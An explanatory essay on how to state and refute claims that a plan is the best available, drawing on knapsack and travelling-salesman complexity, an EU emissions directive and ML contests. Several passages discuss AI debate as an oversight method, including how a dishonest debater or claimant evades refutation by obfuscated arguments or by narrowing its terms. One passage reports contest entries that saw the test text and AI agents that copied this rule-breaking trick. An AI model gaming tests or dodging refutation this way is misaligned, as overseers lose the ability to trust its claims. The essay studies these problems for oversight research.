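# Refuting the claim that a plan or design is the best available

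## What it means to claim that a plan is the best available

An optimality claim is the claim that no available option scores higher than the one proposed. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to design its backup power supply, and the system returns a design with a note that no better design fits the budget. The engineer approving it can check that the generators carry the load and that the wiring meets the safety code, but she cannot check the note in the same way, because it concerns all the designs the hospital could have had instead, most of which nobody has drawn.

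The obvious way to prove the system wrong is to produce a better design, but that may be as hard as the job the hospital gave the system. AI researchers would class this as a problem of scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise AI systems on work too complex for them to check unaided. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. The agent makes many decisions, each with several plausible options, and even an expert would find the finished work very hard to judge directly. If the agent also claims that no better analysis of the data is possible, the expert faces the same difficulty as the engineer.

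### A statement about every option

The claimant is the party that says its plan is best, and the challenger is the party that tries to refute it. The claim needs an option set, which is the plans that count as available, and a yardstick, which is the measure that ranks them. Write S for the option set and v(y) for the score of option y. To claim that plan x is the best is then to claim:

for every y in S, v(y) ≤ v(x).

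"This plan works" is a much weaker claim than "this plan is the best available". It means that x is in S, perhaps with a minimum score, and it concerns x alone. Textbooks on optimisation distinguish the two claims. Lecture notes from the University of Washington define a feasible solution as any point that satisfies the constraints, whatever its score, and an optimal solution as a feasible one that does at least as well as every other feasible one. They also define a locally optimal solution, which does at least as well as the feasible points in some neighbourhood of it. A system that has tried small changes to its plan and found no improvement has evidence that the plan is locally optimal, which is easy to mistake for evidence about the whole option set.

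For example, a funder might have a budget of 10 and four projects, each of which it can fund once or not at all.

| Project | Cost | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 30 |
| B | 5 | 24 |
| C | 5 | 23 |
| D | 4 | 16 |

The claimant proposes A with D, worth 46, and says that this is the best selection. There is something to be said for it. Project A offers the most worth per unit of cost (30/6 = 5), and once the funder has paid for A, only D still fits. To check that the proposal works takes two sums: 6 + 4 = 10, which is within the budget, and 30 + 16 = 46, which is the worth the claimant stated. Neither sum bears on any other selection. Four projects make 16 possible sets, counting the empty one, so the optimality claim covers fifteen sets besides the proposed one. Each of the fifteen must either cost more than 10 or be worth no more than 46. (A selection worth exactly 46 would be a tie, and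 a tie leaves the claim standing.)

People can learn that a plan works long before they learn that it is the best. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found the route on 18 March 2003, and anyone with the data could add up its length. Researchers proved it was the shortest only on 20 May 2004, after a computation that would have kept a single computer busy for about 85 years. The route had not changed in those fourteen months, but the researchers had learned that every other route was at least as long.

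### The witness against a false claim

Denying an optimality claim means asserting that some y in S has v(y) > v(x). Any such y is a witness, a short piece of evidence that refutes the claim on its own. For the four projects, a witness would be a list of a few letters, which the funder could check with the same two sums as before.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computing problems need, has exact terms for this situation. It deals mostly with yes-or-no questions, and a method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

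- P is the class of questions that a computer can answer fast.
- NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check fast.
- coNP is the class of questions for which every "no" has such a proof.

Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, use Sudoku to illustrate the gap between finding a solution and checking one. A puzzle can take a long time to solve, but a completed grid takes seconds to check. *Lecture 17*, from an MIT course on the theory of computation, jokingly expands NP as "nifty proofs" and stresses that only yes answers have them. *Complexity Theory*, Gur's lecture course at Cambridge, describes the step from NP to coNP as changing the quantifier from "there exists" to "for all".

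Choosing projects under a budget is a standard problem in this theory, called the knapsack problem. In the MIT lecture's version, the question is whether some selection costs at most C and is worth at least V. This question is in NP because any such selection proves a "yes". The worths in the example are whole numbers, so a selection that beats 46 must be worth at least 47, and the claimant is wrong exactly if the answer for C = 10 and V = 47 is "yes". The question "is A with D the best selection?" is therefore in coNP, and a better selection proves a "no" in one line.

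If the answer is "yes", there may be no comparably short proof. The knapsack problem is NP-complete, so a computer can quickly translate every question in NP into a knapsack question. As Gur notes for NP-complete problems in general, it follows that every question in coNP can be translated in the same way into the opposite question, "does every affordable selection fall short of V?" If every "yes" answer to that question had a short, checkable proof, then so would every "yes" answer in coNP, and NP and coNP would be the same class. Researchers believe that they differ, though nobody has proved it. This result concerns the general problem, and particular cases can be easy. With sixteen sets, for example, one can check them all. But for large problems, someone who correctly claims that a plan is the best may have no short proof, while a challenger who has found a better plan can always prove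 the claim wrong by showing that plan.

A short witness can still be hard to find. Forty projects can be combined into more than a trillion sets. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Basu and Sabin describe it as still unsettled at the end of November 2026 and say that most computer scientists expect P and NP to differ. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes the conjecture as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The proofs leave P versus NP open.

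### AI debate

The challenger can be a second AI system, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. They were concerned with tasks where a person cannot reliably judge an answer even after seeing it. In the basic game, two agents receive the same question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent wins the other loses, and training pushes each to win as often as it can. The judge is weaker than either agent but only has to decide between the two sides, not solve the task.

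The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. The proposal also needs agents of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger agent could tell lies that its opponent cannot expose. Using two copies of one model meets this requirement.

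"AI safety via debate" reports one experiment, which used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture, and two agents who saw the whole picture took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one that it had to name in advance. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% of the time on pixels from the debate. This partly supports the paper's central claim, but the honest agent knew the right answer from the start, and someone trying to refute a claim that a plan is the best available usually doesn't know a better plan.

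On paper, debate and optimality claims fit together very well. Irving and colleagues write a debate of two moves as

there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1,

where q is the question, the first agent (Alice) picks x, the second (Bob) picks y, and H is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. Let x be a plan and y a rival plan, and let the judge rule for Alice unless y is available and better. Alice can then be sure of winning only if she opens with a best plan, since Bob would otherwise name a better one. Two moves are enough to cover an option set of any size. With more moves the game can settle harder questions, and if the number of moves may grow as a fixed power of the question's length, it covers every question that a computer can answer with an amount of memory limited in the same way. The authors present this as an analogy and do not expect practical systems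 to get that far.

Writing "for every y" makes the strong assumption that Bob finds a better plan whenever one exists. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption explicit by defining its two debaters as all-powerful. Alice writes out an entire computation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. Under that assumption, the paper proves that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. But this reduces only the judge's work. With four hundred projects instead of four, the judge still does two sums, though somewhat longer ones, while Bob's search becomes vastly larger.

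Theorists ran into the obfuscated arguments problem once they took into account that real debaters have limits. Li and colleagues describe how a dishonest debater can, with little effort, produce a false argument that the opponent cannot efficiently refute. A false claim that a plan is the best available takes only one sentence to make, so it poses the same problem whenever the better plan is hard to find.

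Li and colleagues offer a protocol that avoids the problem for some claims. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob either contests one of them or shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in them, in which case she loses. In their example, a claim holds if most papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking a random paper from her two thirds. If she says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

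An optimality claim argued option by option is even more fragile. The claim that A with D is best breaks into fifteen sub-claims, one for each other set, and all of them must be true. If just one were false, Bob would find it with a random pick one time in fifteen, or less than one time in a trillion if there were forty projects. The protocol would reject such an argument as too sensitive. Alice would need an argument that rules out many options at once, and for some true claims she may not have one.

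Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which one can consult case by case but has no formula for. This limit applies when plans are judged by someone's opinion and nobody knows anything about how that opinion works beyond the answers it gives. It need not hold for the funder's table, where worth is calculated by addition.

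### When people dispute the values

When there is a table, a witness settles the argument because everyone accepts the numbers. Many plans have no such table. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, compare several questions that two AI systems might debate. It is straightforward to see which side was right about the solution to a set of equations or the winner of a game of Go. But they warn that when the question is which restaurant to visit tonight, or which of two immigration policies does more good, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer.

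Their formal model helps show why. It distinguishes between an answer's distance from the truth and the tests the judge can run. For the restaurant question, that distance is how dissatisfied the diner would be at each place, which nobody can observe beforehand. The judge can compare two menus, which is easier but possibly less reliable. A challenger can therefore name a restaurant that really is better and still lose when the judge compares the menus.

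So when people dispute how to measure plans, the challenger must still defend a correct witness. In the holiday example that Irving and colleagues use, the better destination wins only after its advocate answers an objection about a passport. The same would happen in the funder example if the worths in the table were forecasts. A challenger might propose a selection with a higher total on the listed figures, and the claimant could reply that the forecast for one of its projects is far too high. The judge would then have to assess that forecast, which is harder than adding up a column, and the claimant can raise the objection against a good rival as easily as against a bad one. If the debate stops before the challenger answers, the judge may well uphold a false claim even though the challenger has presented a better plan.

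## Stating the claim so that it can be refuted

When a challenger produces a better plan, the claimant can dispute the plan's value or change the claim. Suppose a cement works asks an AI system how to reduce the dust from its chimney. The system recommends a filter as the best available. It leaves 6 milligrams of dust in each cubic metre of gas and costs €4 million a year. An engineer then finds one that leaves 5 milligrams and costs €3 million. The system might reply that only a Japanese firm makes that filter, so it was not available. It might reply that its own filter uses less water, and that water mattered more. Or it might reply that its claim covered only the filters known at the time, when nobody had tried the other one on cement dust.

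Any of these replies could be true. But "best available" left these points open, so the engineer cannot tell whether the system is explaining its claim or abandoning it. In symbols, "not available" removes the rival from S, "water mattered more" replaces v with another measure, and "known at the time" gives S an earlier date. A claimant that has already seen the rival needs only one such change to rule it out, and can make another when someone finds the next rival. The two sides therefore have to fix the terms before anyone starts to search.

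### Four readings of "best available"

People use the phrase in at least four ways, and the same rival can refute one reading while leaving another untouched.

| Reading | What refutes it | What would support it | Who is placed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible: no plan that meets the constraints scores higher | Any better plan that meets them, whoever finds it and whenever | A proof that covers the whole option set | Anyone who can check the proof; without one, perhaps nobody |
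| Best known: no plan on record at a stated date scores higher | A better plan that was on record at that date | A documented search of the literature, registers or leaderboards | Specialists in the field and whoever keeps the record |
| Best this system can find: it would produce nothing better with a stated amount of time and computing | A better plan from the same system within that budget | Many separate runs with varied instructions, none of which does better | Whoever can run the system; the system may know more than it shows |
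| No improvement worth its cost | A better plan whose gain exceeds the cost of getting it | An estimate of the largest gain still possible, set against the cost of searching and switching | Whoever pays the cost and receives the gain |

The best known plan can be a long way from the best possible one. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people try to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives the starting point in early 2024 as the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100 graphics processors. By January 2025 the contestants needed only 3 minutes, and the record stayed near there until July. Over the next three months it fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds, and *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) reports a record of 81.2 seconds in May 2026. Someone who called the three-minute method the best known in June 2025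 was right. Someone who called it the best possible was wrong by more than half, though six months without much progress would have seemed to support them. (Algorithms have records of the same kind, such as the fewest multiplications known for multiplying two matrices.)

The best result a system has found so far is also not necessarily the best it can find. The AI company Prime Intellect set two coding agents to work on the speedrun, and by the time it began its last round of runs, the human record had overtaken them. Its staff write that they had to intervene early to make clear to the agents that the goal was to keep improving on each new record, not just to beat 3,500 training steps, and that this mattered a lot. The agents' written instructions had included this goal from the start. The agents' best result before the intervention was therefore poor evidence of the best they could do.

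The reading about cost also requires deciding whether to count the cost of searching. Before the engineer looks for another filter, a month of her time may well be worth more than any likely saving. Once she has found one, the month is gone either way, and she has only the cost of switching to weigh against the gain. The claim can therefore be true before the search and false after it. Claiming that a plan is best in this sense is close to claiming that it is good enough.

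### What to fix before the search

Before either side looks for a rival, they should write down the following.

1. Which of the four readings the claimant means.
2. The option set, as a test that people can apply to a plan they have never seen, such as "any filter that a supplier will deliver to this site within twelve months". A list of named candidates is easier to apply, but it leaves out the plans that nobody had thought of, and a challenger is quite likely to bring one of those.
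3. The constraints, with their units and limits.
4. The yardstick and the conditions of measurement. If the yardstick is someone's judgement, the terms should name the person and the question she will answer.
5. The date and the state of knowledge. This covers which plans people knew of and also which facts they may use to score them. A plan can be the best on the forecasts of March and turn out badly in December, and the two sides need to agree which of these counts.
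6. The margin m. A rival y then refutes the claim only if v(y) > v(x) + m.
7. What the challenger has to hand over, what would disqualify it, and who rules on a dispute.

The claimant should not write these terms alone. A system that is allowed to choose which alternatives count can make its claim true by narrowing it, for example to "the best of the designs that use the parts I selected". Such a claim can be precise but useless. The person who asked for the plan should say which alternatives she would have accepted, and she should settle disputes about the terms or appoint someone who will.

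### A policy with several goals

The European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU on industrial and livestock rearing emissions* (2010) bases the emission limits in a factory's permit on "best available techniques" and defines each word of that phrase separately. "Techniques" include both the technology and the way people design, build, maintain, operate and decommission the installation. They are "available" if they are developed on a scale that allows the industry to use them under economically and technically viable conditions. They need not be made or used in the Union, as long as the operator has reasonable access to them, so a Japanese filter can count if a cement works can buy it. The directive classes novel techniques that might do better "if commercially developed" separately as emerging techniques, so a laboratory prototype would not refute a claim about the best available ones.

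For the cement works, a refutable claim might read: "As of 1 October 2026, no filter that a supplier will deliver here within twelve months and that keeps dust to a monthly average of 10 milligrams or less costs over €100,000 a year less than the recommended one." The engineer can refute this with a written quotation for another filter and dust readings from a plant that uses it. The system cannot then reject that filter because of where it was made or because it uses water, since the claim excludes neither.

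The directive is much less exact about "best", by which it means whatever protects the environment as a whole most effectively, and it counts people's health and the climate as part of that. This covers several goals and gives no weights for them. (An amendment of 2024 also rewrote the definitions of "available" and "best", so a claim that relies on them should say which version it means.)

When there are several goals and no weights, the usual standard is Pareto optimality. A plan is Pareto optimal if no option in S is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The table below lists five filters, and lower figures are better in both columns.

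| Filter | Dust left (mg per cubic metre) | Cost (€ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 5.0 |

The system recommended filter 4. Filter 3 leaves less dust and costs less, which refutes the recommendation however much the works cares about either goal. The four filters other than filter 4 are all Pareto optimal, and a claimant could call most of them the best by choosing suitable weights. Let k be the amount, in millions of euros a year, that the works would pay to remove one more milligram of dust, and add k times the dust to each filter's cost. The totals are 2 + 10k for filter 1, 3 + 5k for filter 3 and 5 + 3k for filter 5. Filter 1 is the best if k is below 0.2, filter 3 if k is between 0.2 and 1, and filter 5 if k is above 1. A claimant that can choose k after seeing the rival filter can defend any of these three.

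Filter 2, by contrast, is not the best for any value of k, because it beats filter 1 only if k is above 0.9 and filter 3 only if k is below 0.025. A challenger can therefore refute "filter 2 is the best balance of cost and dust" by naming both of the other filters, without knowing k. This refutation works only if the filters are compared by a weighted sum. If the rule is instead to buy the cheapest filter that leaves no more than 9 milligrams of dust, filter 2 is the best choice.

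Adding goals makes the claim harder to refute. If filter 4 uses the least water of the five and water becomes a third goal, filter 4 is Pareto optimal too, because every other filter uses more water. The terms therefore have to list all the goals. To claim that a plan is "the best" and not just "Pareto optimal", the claimant also needs weights or some other rule for trading one goal against another. Without such a rule, a judge may find two plans too different to rank, a possibility Irving and colleagues acknowledge for holidays in Bali and Alaska.

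### A neural-network architecture

"This is the best architecture for a small language model" is too vague to test, but a contest in 2026 came close to making such claims testable. OpenAI (2026) set the terms of Parameter Golf, which ran from 18 March to 30 April. Entrants had to fit a model and its training code into 16 megabytes, defined as 16,000,000 bytes rather than 16,777,216, and train the model within ten minutes on eight H100 processors, using a fixed set of text. Entries were scored by bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen, with lower scores being better. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, analysed the entries and found that the best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058.

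"Best known" had a fairly definite meaning when the contest closed. The date still mattered, because OpenAI accepted an entry scoring 1.057 that was submitted on 1 May, after the deadline. That entry refutes the claim that 1.058 is the best known score, but not the claim that 1.058 was the best score submitted by the deadline.

A low score was not enough to refute anything, either. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 entries that scored below 0.9 because they suspected that the models had had access to the test text. In OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the organisers say that they reproduced each entry on the record leaderboard and checked that it was a record when it came in. They also say that some entries broke the rules and scored unusually well, and that other entrants' AI agents then copied the invalid idea. Excluding a rival for having seen the test text closely resembles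 the cement system's "it was not available", but a test on unseen text already rules out seeing the text, whereas nobody had ruled out Japanese filters.

A new record in the contest also had to beat the old one by a margin of at least 0.005 nats (a nat is a unit of information, like a bit), with enough repeated runs to show that luck was an unlikely explanation. Such a margin helps prevent noise from refuting a claim, but it can also let the claim stand when the plan is open to many improvements, each too small to meet the margin. Paudel and Sheshappanavar note that single techniques rarely improved the score by more than 1%, although the total improvement was 13.6%. Challengers should therefore be free to combine improvements in one rival, and the judge should measure that rival against the original plan.

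Even so, the contest ranked whole entries rather than architectures. One early entrant improved the score by 0.032 just by giving the model more context for each prediction when it read the test text. A claim about architectures has to say whether everything else stays the same or each architecture gets the training and testing methods that suit it best, since the winner may differ. The comparison group also matters. Across all 1,430 entries with usable scores, those that used a compression method called GPTQ did better on average by 0.155 bits per byte, but among the 429 strongest entries they did very slightly worse than the rest. Paudel and Sheshappanavar add that the best configurations would change if the contest's budget were tighter or looser.

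### A proof strategy

Suppose an AI system says that induction is the best strategy for proving that the first n odd numbers add up to n². Induction proves a statement for 1, then shows that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. A challenger proposes writing the sum forwards and then backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to 2n, so the two copies make 2n² and one copy makes n².

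The claim could be that no proof is shorter, in characters, than the one the system wrote, since length can be measured for a finished proof but not for a strategy. The option set would be the texts that a named proof-checking program accepts, using a named version of its library of known results. The terms must also say which library results a proof may cite. If the library already contains the theorem, a rival proof can cite it in one line, and the system will reply that this was not available. The claim should also define or omit the word "induction", because the facts about sums that the challenger relies on may themselves rest on induction, and the system could then say that the rival proof uses the system's strategy.

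These terms make the claim definite. In principle, one could settle it by trying every shorter text, since there are only finitely many. But if the proof has 200 characters and the alphabet has 100 symbols, there are about 10³⁹⁸ shorter texts. Stating a claim exactly makes it clear what would refute it, but may not make the refutation any easier to find.

An unsolved problem has no finished proof to measure, so "the best strategy" usually means the one most likely to succeed within a given time. A rival strategy that succeeds doesn't refute the claim by itself, because the strategy less likely to succeed sometimes works. To test the claim, the two sides would need to try both strategies on a set of similar problems.

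### An early test of commitment in advance

An experiment with handwritten digits that Irving and colleagues reported in 2018 provides some early evidence that commitment helps the honest side. In both versions of the experiment, an honest agent and a liar revealed pixels to a classifier that acted as judge. The agents were not trained, but chose pixels by searching through possible continuations of the game, with full access to the judge. In the version without commitment, the liar won if the classifier settled on any wrong digit. In the other, the liar had to name one wrong digit before play began, and the classifier only compared that digit with the true one. To give the liar its best chance, they played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted a win for the liar if it won any of these games.

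| Pixels revealed | Honest agent's mean win rate without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest agent gained because the liar had to commit early, not simply because the classifier had two digits to choose from instead of ten. A liar allowed to name its digit after the last pixel would pick whichever wrong digit then looked most likely, and would win in exactly the cases where the classifier's first choice among all ten was wrong. The version without commitment is therefore equivalent to having the liar commit late, which makes the comparison fairer than it looks. Early commitment stops the liar from adapting its lie and tells the honest agent which lie to refute. The experiment does not show how much each effect contributed.

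The results apply to plans only by analogy. The liar committed to one label for an image, and each of the nine false labels was plainly false to anyone who saw the whole picture. A claimant that has fixed its options and the measure for comparing them can still argue about forecasts, costs and side effects. The debaters also had a special advantage, because they saw something that the judge could not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews later debates between language models and reports that, without such hidden information, debate does not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly.

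The lies that still succeeded mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8 was particularly easy, for example. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the agents could reveal only pixels with ink on them. An honest agent could have disproved the claim that a digit was an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules did not allow this.

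## Finding a better plan

Once the two sides have agreed on the terms, the challenger can look for a better plan. In the funder's case, projects B and C together cost 5 + 5 = 10, which the budget allows, and are worth 24 + 23 = 47. The claimant's selection, A and D, is worth 46, so the claim is false.

Buying projects in order of worth per unit of cost (A at 5, B at 4.8, C at 4.6, D at 4) selects A and D. The rule fails here because buying A leaves only enough money for D, the worst value of the four.

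The funder can't find the mistake by making small changes to the plan. Projects A and D use the whole budget, so the funder can't add another, and dropping either one only reduces the plan's worth. The only other small changes are four swaps.

| Change to A with D | New selection | Cost | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace A with B | B, D | 9 | 40 |
| Replace A with C | C, D | 9 | 39 |
| Replace D with B | A, B | 11 | 54 |
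| Replace D with C | A, C | 11 | 53 |

The first two are worth less than 46 and the last two exceed the budget. A with D is therefore locally optimal, if its neighbours are the selections that differ from it by one addition, removal or swap. The better plan shares no project with it. A challenger who reaches that plan by single swaps has to go through a selection that is worth much less or exceeds the budget.

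### Why refuting can be as hard as the original task

In the worst case, finding a better plan is no easier for the challenger than finding the best plan was for the claimant, even though the challenger only has to beat one plan and can start from it.

The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, in which the task is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities, given the distance between every two. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1977) proved in *On the Complexity of Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem* that deciding whether there is a shorter tour than a given one is NP-complete. Deciding whether a given tour is the shortest is therefore coNP-complete. A fast way to judge every such claim would also give a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

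Their construction starts with n cities and roads between some pairs of them. Suppose we know a route that follows roads through every city once, but no road leads from its last city back to its first. We set the distance between two cities at 1 if a road joins them and at 2 if none does. Closing the route into a round trip gives a tour with n − 1 steps of length 1 and one of length 2, so its length is n + 1. A shorter tour must have length n, which means following a road at every step. Deciding whether a road network has such a round trip was already known to be NP-complete. Most of the paper is spent proving that the problem stays NP-complete even when we already know a one-way route through every city.

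De Biasi reached the same result from a different starting point in *NPC Pill #2* (2014). He began with 3SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of a set of variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions, where each condition offers three ways to satisfy it. His proof turns any such list into a road network with a known one-way route, and the network has a round trip exactly if some choice satisfies all the conditions. Whoever beats the tour has then also solved the logic problem. (De Biasi thought that the result was new, and learned of the 1977 proof only after publishing his own.)

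Agreeing on a margin does not remove the difficulty. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz also made the missing roads much longer than 2, so that any tour using even one of them is far too long. Therefore, for any given percentage, it is NP-complete to decide whether a tour exceeds the shortest by more than that percentage. A tour could be ten times as long as the shortest, and a challenger might still have no fast way to improve it.

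*0/1–Integer Programming* (Schulz, Weismantel and Ziegler, 1995) connects improving a plan with finding the best one much more directly. Its result covers every problem in which each decision is a yes or a no and the worths add up, as in the funder's table. Suppose the funder has a helper who, given any affordable selection and any list of worths, either names a better selection or says correctly that there is none. The funder could reach the best plan by asking repeatedly, but this could take very long because each answer might gain only one unit of worth. The paper shows how to reach the best plan with few requests.

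The funder writes the worths in binary and begins with only the first digit of each. The funder asks for improvements until there are none, then adds the second digit, and so on, always starting from the last selection reached. The four projects' worths, 30, 24, 23 and 16, are 11110, 11000, 10111 and 10000 in binary.

| Digits used | A | B | C | D | A with D | B with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
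| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| 4 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 23 | 23 |
| 5 | 30 | 24 | 23 | 16 | 46 | 47 |

If the funder starts from A with D, the helper finds nothing better in the first four rounds and names B with C in the fifth. In general, each new digit doubles the old worths and adds at most 1 to each project. Doubling doesn't change which selection is best, so with n projects the new best selection is worth at most n more than the old one. Each improvement gains at least 1, so a round has at most n improvements. With 400 projects worth up to a million each, there are 20 rounds and at most 8,000 improvements, even though there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible selections.

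A challenger who could always find an improvement quickly when one exists, using altered values as well as the real ones, could also find the best plan quickly. If finding the best plan is NP-hard, no such challenger exists unless P = NP. But a challenger who only has to refute one bad plan, using one set of values, may have a much easier task.

### Tours that resist every small change

The funder's example needs two swaps. *Some Examples of Difficult Traveling Salesman Problems* (Papadimitriou and Steiglitz, 1978) constructs problems where the number of changes needed grows with the size of the problem. Each problem links k groups of eight cities, called diamonds. A tour that avoids the longest links can cross a diamond in only two ways, east to west or north to south, and if it crosses one diamond from north to south, it has to cross them all that way.

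The unique shortest tour crosses every diamond from east to west and has length 8k. The next shortest are the 2ᵏ⁻¹(k − 1)! tours that cross every diamond from north to south. One city on the north–south circuit has no short link to any other diamond, so these tours have length M + 5k, where M can be as large as one likes. All the remaining tours are at least 2M long.

For k = 10, there are 80 cities, one best tour of length 80, and 185,794,560 next-best tours, each of which may be a million times longer. Each next-best tour differs from the best in 30 of its 80 links, and changing fewer than 30 never improves it. There are over 10²¹ ways to choose 30 links out of 80, so a challenger cannot try them all.

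Papadimitriou and Steiglitz then ran two local search methods on these problems from many starting tours. One, 3-opt, changes up to three links at a time. The other, Lin–Kernighan, follows a promising chain of changes much further, and they thought it was probably the best local search method of its day. They also ran Lin–Kernighan on a version of the problem with distances changed to satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third city is never shorter than going direct.

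| Runs that found the best tour | 24 cities | 40 cities |
|---|---|---|
| 3-opt | 0 of 39 | 0 of 21 |
| Lin–Kernighan | 0 of 56 | 0 of 43 |
| Lin–Kernighan, with the triangle inequality | 24 of 66 | 3 of 58 |

In the original problems, 89 of the 99 Lin–Kernighan runs ended at one of the next-best tours. A challenger who saw so many separate searches reach the same length might well have believed it was the shortest possible.

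### What the worst case leaves open

All these results are about the worst case. Assuming P ≠ NP, they rule out a fast method that works on every problem of a given kind, but they don't show how hard a particular claim is to refute. The diamonds were built to defeat local search, but on a standard test problem, a knight's tour of an 8 by 8 chessboard, the same Lin–Kernighan program found the best solution in all 12 trials.

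Structure in the distances can help a lot. If they obey the triangle inequality, Papadimitriou and Steiglitz prove that the second-best tour of n cities is longer than the best by at most a fraction 2/n of the best tour's length, or 2.5% for 80 cities. Fast methods can also guarantee a tour within 50% of the shortest, so it would be easy to refute the claim that a tour is the best if it were twice as long as necessary. The table above suggests that finding the shortest tour can still be difficult, since only 3 of 58 runs found it with 40 cities.

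Some plans, however, are hard to check even against their neighbours. The funder can list every swap, but a plan made of continuous quantities, such as how much fuel to send down each of several pipes, has infinitely many neighbours. If the score contains squares and products of the quantities and the constraints are linear, it is NP-hard to decide whether a given plan is even locally optimal (reviewed in Zhang, 2020, *Complexity Aspects of Fundamental Questions in Polynomial Optimization*).

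Nobody has a general test for whether a practical problem, like the hospital's power supply, is closer to the chessboard or to the diamonds. But if the problem is hard, a claimant with limited computing time has probably not examined all the options either, so its claim deserves less trust unless it comes with a proof.

### Ways to search

A small change to the claimed plan takes the least effort to try. It works if the claimant stopped early, or if many small gains can be added together, as they were in the Parameter Golf contest. But the work rises steeply with the size of the change. A tour of 1,000 cities has about 166 million sets of three links, which a computer can go through, but about 10¹⁵ sets of six.

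A challenger who is stuck can restart the search from a different point. Suppose the funder starts with a single project and always makes the addition or swap that gains the most. Starting from B or C leads to B with C, while starting from A or D leads to A with D, where the search stops. Two of the four starts therefore refute the claim. Restarts work when a fair share of the possible starting points lead to a better plan, which was evidently not the case for the diamonds. Choosing starting points that differ from the claimed plan also helps, since a search that begins close to that plan will tend to return to it.

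Another way out is to relax a constraint temporarily. If the funder pretends that the budget is 11, replacing D with B gives A with B, worth 54. That plan costs one unit more than the real budget, so the funder has to repair it, and replacing A with C gives B with C, which is within budget. (Replacing B with D would also repair it, but that leads back to A with D.) The method is useful when good plans are separated by plans that only just break the rules. The challenger must finish the repair, because A with B is outside the option set and so doesn't refute the claim. The funder might still want to know that one more unit of budget would add 7 units of worth.

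Sometimes a better plan already exists in another field. The cement engineer's filter, which nobody had tried on cement dust, would be an example. *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025) describes one from mathematics. The kissing problem is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Ganzhinov found an arrangement of 592 in 11 dimensions through a general study of geometric symmetries, and the 11-dimensional case takes up one paragraph of a 26-page paper. Borrowing works when two problems share a structure that specialists in one of them have overlooked. It is hard to plan for, but asking people or models with different backgrounds should improve the odds of finding such a structure.

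Finally, the challenger can automate the search. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, raised the 11-dimensional record to 593. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution. A language model alters some of the better programs, an evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats. According to Davis, AlphaEvolve needs thousands of candidate programs, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. Even thousands are too many for a person to judge, so this kind of search needs a measure that a computer can apply.

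DeepMind tried the system on over 50 mathematical problems and beat the best known solution on 13 of them. Davis complains that the company described only those 13 and didn't say how much human effort, computing or adjustment of settings the attempts took. Without that information, it is hard to estimate how likely the method is to refute the next claim.

### Karatsuba and Strassen

Some of the clearest refutations of this kind concern multiplication. The method taught in schools multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit multiplications. People had used similar methods for thousands of years. In 1960 the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured at a seminar in Moscow that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as n² in any method. Anatoly Karatsuba, a student who attended, refuted this within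 about a week by finding a method whose number of steps grows more slowly.

The school method of multiplying 23 by 41 uses four products (2 × 4, 2 × 1, 3 × 4 and 3 × 1), while Karatsuba's method uses three.

- 2 × 4 = 8
- 3 × 1 = 3
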